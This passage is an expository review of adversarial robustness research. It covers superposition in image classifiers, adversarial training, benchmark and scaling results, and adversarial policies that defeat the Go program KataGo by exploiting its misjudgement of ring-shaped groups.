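Many networks replace negative values with zero, which makes the first row exactly right. The second row is wrong, because wheels and leaves each appear at half strength, but this error matters little if the two rarely occur together. Superposition therefore works well for sparse features, which are absent from most images.

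In the third row, an attacker adds faint patterns that are the reverse of wheels and leaves, and the network detects whiskers that are not there.

With more features, small changes can add up to a strong false signal. If 100 irrelevant features each overlap with whiskers by 0.1, an attacker who changes each by 0.1 in the harmful direction adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the whisker signal, as much as real whiskers would. In an ordinary image, few of the 100 are present and their effects partly cancel. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, applied to stored features instead of pixels.

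The effect is smaller in the ℓ2 norm. Those 100 changes together have an ℓ2 size of 1, so adding real whiskers would not take a larger perturbation. If n features are spread evenly over d dimensions, an attacker can move a reading by at most √(n/d) times the size of the perturbation. That factor is 1.22 for three features in two dimensions and 2.24 for 100 features in 20.

### Interventions in toy models

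Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, eventually more than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. The researchers then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The damage more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much this explains about real networks.

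Gorton and Lewis went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, which presents four lines of evidence, one of them theoretical. They argue that superposition could account for six known facts about adversarial examples, including their transfer between models and the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. They also argue that interference builds up through a network, because false signals in one layer become inputs to the next. A factor of 2.24 in one layer could grow to about 56 over five layers if the factors simply multiplied.

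The next two lines of evidence come from toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions:

- **Changing superposition.** They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.
- **Changing robustness.** They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard ones. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about half as large in the robust one.

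Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training too. It reduced superposition, but removing it completely took attacks 80% as long as the input.

The sparsity experiment changes the data as well as the network, so it can't perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs activate fewer outputs through which a perturbation can pass. They also found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

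### The test in ResNet18

Researchers cannot set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether more robust networks have less superposition, not whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust. They measured superposition in ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and the others against ℓ2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5.

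They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of directions. More superposition should make this rebuilding less accurate. When the autoencoders could all use the same number of entries, they rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. PGD examples also activated an average of 351 entries in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for ordinary images.

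Neither result shows that superposition made the standard network vulnerable. The autoencoders learned from ordinary images, so they might need more entries to describe unusual activity of any kind. Adversarial training could also make a network robust in some other way, with lower superposition as a by-product.

### Cause or by-product?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard non-robust features, which leaves it with fewer features to store.

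He used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong (values up to 6) and 70 weak (values up to 0.2). He labelled the weak ones non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100.

This outcome is unsurprising given the set-up. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, or about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could erase or reverse any weak feature. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so the weak features are faint but not useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined. Elimadi's interference measurements are harder to interpret than his count of dropped features, because his formula as printed compares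 the 20 hidden units with one another rather than the 100 features.

Still, his explanation weakens two of the four lines of evidence from Gorton and Lewis. If adversarial training reduces superposition by removing fragile features, the reduction is not evidence that superposition caused the vulnerability. The main evidence for that causal claim is then the toy experiment in which they varied sparsity.

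Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, F is about 1.2. By this measure, a layer is in superposition when F exceeds its number of neurons.

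Adversarial training raised F by up to 100% on simple tasks with two classes but lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. The effect also depended on network width. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many, and this pattern was weaker in narrower versions.

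Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. It does refute the prediction that robust networks always store fewer features, and Elimadi's explanation doesn't account for why the number would rise. But a wide layer can gain features without more interference if it has spare dimensions. The two groups also used different measures, so their results for real networks are hard to compare.

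### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, the overlaps between features should predict which perturbation an attacker finds. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an artificial task in which a network must identify the class with the most evidence.

Suppose it stores four classes in two dimensions, with cat opposite ship and dog opposite truck. The score for cat is then the evidence for cat minus the evidence for ship, and the score for dog is the evidence for dog minus the evidence for truck. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best ℓ2 attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to

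vᵢ · (v_target − v_source)

where vᵢ is the arrow for class i. To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker should therefore raise dog and ship and lower cat and truck, all by the same amount.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Ship | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.50 | −0.56 |

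The network now answers "dog", although "cat" still has the most evidence. With four dimensions, it could have scored each class by its own evidence, and its answer would have stayed correct.

In networks with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

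Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. "Sufficient" needs a small qualification, because when the task is to pick the strongest feature, interference causes errors only if some pairs of features overlap more than others. In the triangle of whiskers, wheels and leaves, every pair overlaps equally, and each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total strength of all three. The strongest feature therefore always gets the highest reading, and an attacker can't change which reading is highest without changing which feature is strongest.

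The artificial task also can't contain useful fragile features, because the correct label depends on the evidence after the attack. A perturbation that reverses the evidence also changes the correct answer. The task shows that interference alone can make a network vulnerable, but it can't be used to measure how much interference contributes to vulnerability on photographs compared with fragile features.

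### Why some attacks transfer

The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features the same way, apart from a rotation, the best attack on one is also the best on the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often features occurred together in the data and compared networks trained from different random seeds.

| How features occur together | Arrangement across networks | Attacks that transfer |
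|---|---|---|
| Independently | Varies widely | 5% |
| In pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| In one pattern that links all of them | Nearly identical | 98% |

The first row resembles Nakkiran's bugs because each network has its own accidental overlaps, and an attack that uses them fails on other networks. In the last row, the data determines the overlaps, so the networks share their weaknesses. Attacks can therefore transfer well even when their perturbations look unrelated to the target class.

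Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target.

| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.5 | 1.0 |
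|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The prediction works best in the networks least like those people would use. On CIFAR-10, 0.2 dimensions per class means two numbers determine all ten scores, so changing one score changes most of the others in a fixed pattern. That network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3%, but the overlaps explained less than 3% of the variation in the attack's side effects.

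A network without a narrow layer can still use few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under the strongest penalty, the number of dimensions that carried most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference therefore seems to shape attacks on heavily compressed networks, but much less on the others they tested. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that a formula that predicts the attack doesn't establish where the vulnerability comes from.

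### Can interference explain learning from wrong labels?

A complete account has to explain why networks trained on D_det, a dataset of perturbed images with systematically wrong labels, can classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis propose in a table, but do not test, that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits" (parts of a network that compute something).

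Whether it works depends on how the second network reads the perturbation. In the triangle, the best attack for raising the whiskers reading adds 0.82 to whiskers and subtracts 0.41 from each of the other two features, per unit of budget. Suppose whiskers indicate a cat, and the second network stores all three features separately. As with the leaked features that Goh studied, the added whiskers can outweigh the fixed rule only if the attack is strong enough to reverse the whiskers feature. If it is, whiskers are a useful non-robust feature, and Ilyas and colleagues' explanation applies.

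Interference adds something new only if the second network develops the same overlaps as the first. A perturbed frog labelled "cat" could then produce a strong whiskers reading, even though the attacker added almost no whiskers, and a perturbed cat labelled "deer" could produce a weak one. The second network would learn to link a strong reading with "cat". Real whiskers also produce a strong reading, so the network would recognise ordinary cats too, using a robust feature.

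This is a real alternative, and it resembles the entangled features that Springer and colleagues describe. It also fits Nakkiran's result, because another network should learn nothing from perturbations that exploit overlaps specific to one network. Stevinson and colleagues found some support for this explanation on CIFAR-10, where the overlaps between classes had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across networks trained from different seeds.

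But those networks all had the same design and learned from correct labels. A network trained on D_det has to develop the right overlaps while the visible shapes point to the wrong classes. Networks of several architectures learned from it anyway. Fragile features would explain this without such a coincidence, and Yin and colleagues found faint predictive patterns in photographs that no one had attacked. Interference may contribute to the accuracy on D_det, but fragile features are the simpler explanation for most of it. Researchers could test this by building a relabelled dataset from a toy network with known overlaps and no fragile features.

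### Does superposition make adversarial examples bugs?

Researchers disagreed about which side Elhage and colleagues' result supports. Superposition seems to support the "bug" reading, because the false whiskers are a side effect of how the network stores features and contain no information about cats. It would also explain why bugs are so common, even in large models, since packing features tightly is useful.

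Critics answered that the toy result might only be a correlation. A network that learns more features gives an attacker more features to manipulate, as the "feature" reading predicts. They also objected to the measure of features per dimension, which depends on the squared size of the weights. In many networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the measure without changing any classification. Defenders replied that the toy networks use the same weights to store and reconstruct features, so weight size does matter there. That is true of the toy models, but the measure doesn't carry over to ordinary classifiers.

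The main disagreement was about the shape of networks. Critics argued that if narrow layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found the reverse among networks that need the same amount of computation. They measured depth as the number of blocks of layers and width as the sum of the multipliers that set the number of channels. Robustness rose until depth made up about 70% of the sum of depth and width, then fell rapidly.

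Defenders questioned whether deep, narrow networks have more superposition than shallow, wide ones, since networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons might have about the same amount. The critics answered that each layer has to carry the information about an image, so a narrower layer must hold more of it per neuron.

The evidence from Huang and colleagues can't settle whether vulnerability comes from how networks store features. Halving the width of a convolutional layer cuts its computation to about a quarter, so a network with layers half as wide can have four times as many layers, and twice as many neurons, for the same total computation. The deep, narrow networks may therefore have had more room for features overall. Huang and colleagues also trained all their networks adversarially, so the comparison provides little evidence about how superposition affects standard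 networks.

Which part of a network is narrow also seems to matter. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, again with adversarial training, narrowing the first two stages of a network reduced robustness, while narrowing the last stage could improve it. The idea that less space makes a network more vulnerable therefore fits the early stages but not the last one.

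The distinction between "bug" and "feature" is also less clear here than participants in the debate assumed. Some overlaps differ from network to network and carry no information about the data, so the adversarial examples they produce are bugs in the strict sense. Other overlaps are informative because they reflect which features occur together, though this information may not help anyone recognise the target class.

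### Too little space or the wrong objective?

More data would not remove superposition from the toy networks, but more dimensions would. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited sparse data, the best solution for a network with too few dimensions uses superposition, because storing a rare feature imperfectly lowers the loss more than leaving it out. A network with 100 dimensions for 100 features can keep them all separate and reconstruct every input exactly. A perfect learner would always have enough dimensions, so superposition that results from a shortage of them is a competence deficit. In this respect the account agrees with the parameter-count bounds of Bubeck and Sellke.

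But the objective also matters, because it penalises interference only as often as it occurs in D. If whiskers and wheels never appear in the same photograph, a network can store both in one dimension, with positive values for whiskers and negative values for wheels, and read them perfectly on every image from D. Separating them would not improve the objective, even if the network had spare dimensions. But an attacker can still weaken the whiskers reading by adding faint wheels to a picture of a cat. Gorton and Lewis draw a similar distinction between standard training, which reduces average interference, and adversarial training, which reduces worst-case interference.

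Superposition results from both a lack of competence and the objective, because narrow networks don't have enough space to avoid it and the standard objective allows it even in wide ones.

It is unclear how much a wider network would help in practice. Photographs may contain far more rare features than any network has dimensions, and the standard training objective rewards a network for using added dimensions to store more features. Widening the network could then improve its accuracy while leaving the overlaps between features about as large as before. Even a network that stored each feature in its own dimension, with no interference, could rely on fragile features.

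## Does changing the objective remove the vulnerability?

Adversarial training can test the claim that adversarial examples are a specification problem. It keeps the same network and photographs but changes the objective, so the network must classify each photograph correctly even under the worst perturbation within the budget. If networks are fragile because the standard objective permits or rewards fragility, changing the objective should help far more than improving the learner.

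Changing the objective greatly improves robustness at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, it raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 0.7% to 61.6%. Better standard learners, such as the pretrained transformers that Mahmood and colleagues attacked, have not shown a comparable improvement. However, small improvements can occur even when robust accuracy stays at zero, and larger standard networks may have gained some robustness to very small perturbations, as networks trained with SAM did.

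Adversarial training on photographs gives a learner information that it would hardly ever get from more samples of D, because a camera would almost never record the precise pattern that PGD adds to a photograph. The label for such an image comes from the person who decided that a perturbed cat is still a cat. The gain therefore can't be explained as the effect of data augmentation helping the model learn D better. That explanation would be right for perturbations that D itself might produce, such as faint noise on Nakkiran's black and white squares.

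### What the network uses instead

Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. Crawford and colleagues found that it made the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change a CIFAR-10 network's features four times larger. The average ℓ2 perturbation also grew about fourfold, from 0.38 to 1.61. On SVHN the increase was smaller, from 0.65 to 1.03.

People can also see the new features more easily, which is why images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network tend to look like their labels, while images rebuilt from a standard network do not.

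Attacks provide similar evidence, because PGD follows the gradient and so adds whatever the network treats as a sign of the wrong class. On a standard network, the result is usually a pattern that people ignore. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and found that some of the altered pictures clearly showed an object of the wrong class. They also cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, in which people were easier to fool with images made by attacking a robust network.

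Features that people can see may also be more useful for other kinds of training, though Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods provides only modest support for this.

A network can use features that people can see and still categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which covers 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, reaches this conclusion. The adversarial loss only penalizes sensitivity to small changes, and many ways of grouping images would keep it low.

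### The price in ordinary accuracy

In the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%. We would expect this drop if fragile features carry information that robust ones lack. The drop could also mean that the robust task is harder to learn from 50,000 photographs.

The second explanation accounts for much of the drawback. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and replaced a growing share of the photographs with images generated by a diffusion model. They kept the network, loss and training length the same.

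| Share of generated images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (PGD, 40 steps, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| All | 94.4% | 73.6% |

More varied data raised both figures by about 17 percentage points. If the robust objective had forced the network to give up accuracy, they would have had much less room to rise together.

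Their training loss also has a setting, β, and the higher it is, the more the loss penalises a change in the network's prediction when an attacker perturbs the image. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and did not improve robust accuracy, which went from 71.2% to 70.7%.

It is harder to establish whether adversarial training would still reduce ordinary accuracy with unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, and their most robust network reached 93.68%. But *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, warns that the top scores come from a mixture of architectures and so do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. They may also come from networks with access to more photographs. A fair test would train the same large network on the same data under both objectives, at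 several scales. The existing figures are compatible with no lasting loss of accuracy or with a small one, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under attack. In April 2026 the top entry was still a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for a large vision transformer, but RobustBench had not listed it by then.

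Differences of a point or two between entries mean little, because a new attack can remove them. One 2024 method scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the method lowered its score to 73.10%.

For ImageNet, researchers usually set the perturbation budget at 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% accuracy under attack at that budget, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network in their comparison.

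| Network | Test | Parameters | Additional training images | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | not listed | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller WideResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79 million | generated | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest WideResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | not listed | 300 million, generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
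| Wu and colleagues, vision transformer | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 302 million | 50 million, generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, vision transformer | ImageNet, 4/255 | 1,013 million | about 1.3 billion, from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% |

These are large efforts for such simple tasks. Training the network in the third row to sort thumbnails into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of them under attack.

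### Scale under each objective

If a network still makes adversarial errors after being trained for robustness, those errors may reflect a lack of competence rather than a misspecified objective. Suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog, people still see a dog, and an adversarially trained network answers "cat". The adversarial loss counts this mistake, which the standard loss would hardly ever do. If some other classifier could avoid the mistake without making more errors elsewhere, the network has failed at its own objective, which is a competence deficit. Human vision suggests that such a classifier exists for many of these images.

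Experiments that keep the adversarial objective and improve the learner support this interpretation:

- **More data.** The experiment with generated images is the clearest case. It fits the large gap that Schmidt and colleagues found between robust accuracy on training and test images, because their network had learned to resist attacks on the photographs it knew but not on new ones.
- **Longer training.** Wu and colleagues raised the AutoAttack score of one transformer from 71.31% to 72.52% by training it for three times as long.
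- **A suitable optimiser.** The same transformer reached 94.35% ordinary accuracy with one method of updating its parameters, and only 75.06% with another that works well for convolutional networks.
- **A better use of computation.** The previous record holder on CIFAR-10 had 267 million parameters. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, and it scored almost one percentage point higher.

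The ImageNet results show that model size and data depend on each other. Wang and colleagues began with ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, then used larger collections.

| Network and training data | Images processed in main stage | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge, ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
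| Large, with 13 million photographs | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large, with 13 million photographs | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge, with 13 million photographs | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge, with about 1.3 billion web images | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from the large to the huge network added 0.2 points of robust accuracy with ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with the bigger collection. Increasing only the size of the network would therefore have made scale seem hardly to matter. However, the last row changes more than scale, because the web images have captions instead of class labels, and the network learned to match images to captions before a final stage of training on ImageNet.

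Adversarially trained networks still have bugs that a better learner might remove. Crawford and colleagues applied their score for telling bugs from features to the adversarially trained ResNet-50. At 8/255, 26.1% of the successful attacks scored below 0.05, which indicates a bug. The attack turned about 26 correct answers per 100 images into errors, so roughly seven exploited quirks specific to that network. The other 19 changed features that its sister networks shared, compared with about 93 for the standard network.

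There is much less evidence on how scale affects robustness when robustness is not part of the objective. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. But the "attacks" were random noise, masks, pasted objects, common image damage and changes of style, none of which searches for the worst perturbation within a budget. The models also differed in how they were trained, and Zimmerli concludes that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale alone. The study is evidence that larger models handle unusual images better, but it provides little evidence about their robustness to PGD.

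Scale therefore seems to greatly improve worst-case robustness mainly after researchers have changed the objective. This favours the specification reading for standard training and the competence reading for much of the vulnerability that remains after the change. The main missing evidence is a test of standard networks of increasing size, all trained the same way and attacked at several small perturbation budgets.

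### Would a perfect robust learner reach 100%?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate where improvement would stop. They trained adversarial networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. With perfect training images it has the form

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, and D, in this formula only, is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term is the loss due to a network that is too small, and the second is the loss due to too few images. Both shrink towards zero as the learner improves, leaving E.

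The distinction resembles the one between competence and specification. The first two terms measure a lack of competence, and E estimates the loss of a learner with unlimited size and data. In one version of the fit, E was 0.48, and a network trained with 10²⁵ operations would have a loss of 0.53. With images from one of the best real generators, the figures were 0.56 and 0.61. So at over a thousand times the computation of the paper's best network, nearly all the remaining loss would be impossible to remove with more scale, and better generated images would help more.

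The floor corresponds to about 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimated that reaching it would require roughly 10³⁰ operations. That would take 25,000 of the most powerful processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

Both estimates are long extrapolations, and they cover only one family of convolutional networks trained with one method. Wu and colleagues' transformer later outperformed the best of those networks, using a sixth as many distinct generated images of slightly lower quality. A different design may therefore have a lower floor, or reach the same floor with fewer resources. E estimates the loss of a WideResNet trained under ideal conditions, which could be well above the loss of a perfect learner.

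### Attacks that change the picture

A floor of 90% is puzzling if people see no difference between the original and attacked images, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best network. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the originals. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

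In one example, an attack altered a photograph of a horse without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255, and people no longer agreed that the image showed a horse. The benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. About 280 of those were deceptive, meaning most of the raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object of the labelled class.

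These 727 images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people's judgement of them changed too. They account for 7.3 of the 26.3 points the network lost. The other 19 points come from failures on images that people could still recognise, so most of the gap is real.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

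Bartoldson and colleagues calculated the human figures by assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, but they didn't test this. The attack was also aimed at the network, so human accuracy might be lower if someone could search for the perturbations that most confuse people. The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau of about 90%, but this could be a coincidence because each figure could easily be several points off.

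The deceptive images also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust because photographs from different classes lie far apart. Even if existing photographs do, an attacker can create a new picture that is close to a photograph of a horse but that most people place in another class. A classifier that agrees with them about that picture would be scored as not robust on it.

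### What a pixel budget leaves out

The adversarial loss requires a model to ignore every change below a certain size in a chosen norm, but it is meant to make the model ignore changes that don't matter to people. A handwritten 4 illustrates the difference. Suppose the 4 has an open top and the picture has 28 × 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table compares three changes to the picture.

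| Change | Largest change to one value (ℓ∞) | Overall size (ℓ2) | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grain that moves every value by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | A grainy 4 |
| Five pixels turned from black to white, closing the top | 1 | 2.2 | A 9 |
| The whole digit moved one pixel sideways, so that about 60 values along its edges flip | 1 | 7.7 | The same 4 |

Only the second change, the stroke that turns the 4 into a 9, would change a person's answer, yet it has the smallest ℓ2 size. An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 would cover both the harmless grain and the stroke, so a model robust within that budget would have to call the new picture a 4. This error, in which the model's answer stays the same when people's answer changes, is called excessive invariance and is the reverse of an adversarial example. If similar nines also occur in the data, the adversarial objective contradicts itself, because the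 same picture is within the budget of both a 4 and a 9. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 would allow the grain and exclude the stroke, but it would also exclude the harmless sideways shift.

A perfect learner would still have this problem, because it lies in the objective. Ordinary robustness tests can't detect it, because any answer that matches the original label is counted as correct. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues was counted as correct on 7,371 attacked images, but people might label some of them differently from the original.

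Training against one kind of perturbation also leaves a network vulnerable to other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy was 71.0% against those and 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks of size 2, but 46.7% against attacks with an ℓ1 budget of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a small change to each of the 150,528 values, for a total of about 2,360. The ℓ1 budget is far smaller in total, but it lets the attacker move 75 values from one end of the range to the other, and training included no changes like that.

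Scale did help here. Earlier ℓ∞-trained networks in the same comparison scored between 14.7% and 33.8% on the ℓ1 attack, so the larger network did better even against perturbations its objective did not include. Part of the weakness against unfamiliar attacks is evidently a lack of competence, or at least something that broader data can reduce.

Robustness is lower when an attacker can choose among many kinds of change. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack. When each model faced the attack it handled worst, accuracy fell below random guessing. Training can also fail to cover everyday changes, such as the fog in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Zimmerli found that adversarially fine-tuned networks coped better with structural changes but not with changes in colour.

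Researchers could add more norms, shifts and colour changes to the training objective, but a longer list would still not rule out changes like the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9. Bartoldson and colleagues propose that attacks should produce only images that still fit their original label. People can check the images in a benchmark, but training would require a program to check millions of perturbed images. That program would need to recognise objects as people do, even under attack, which is the ability that adversarial training is supposed to produce.

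## Does the account hold outside image classification?

Whether an image classifier has made a mistake depends on what people see, and a limit on pixel changes only roughly captures that. In the board game Go, by contrast, the rules determine who has won, and an attacker may play any legal move. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any person. If adversarial failures arose only because training objectives leave out human perception, these programs should be very hard to exploit.

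### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

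Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed and trained the adversary only on its own moves in games against KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary's own network started out random, and it played against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

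Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead. They blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. The table shows how the new adversary did against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
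|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo, at 4,096 visits, is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

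### The misjudged ring

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones. KataGo's stones now form a ring with enemy stones inside and outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

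In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer reported that the program solves similar problems when there is no large ring but consistently fails when there is one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes his hypothesis that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local procedure that fails on larger groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its operations combine information from neighbouring points. It might, for example, count the empty points next to a group by passing totals from stone to stone. That would work along a line of stones, but in a closed ring the totals could travel all the way round, and the network would count the same points repeatedly.

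Other programs have the same weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

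All these programs are wrong about the ring under the rules of Go. An attack can therefore transfer between separately trained networks because they make the same mistake, even if they share no hidden knowledge.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, to 0 out of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against defended versions, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing a ring.

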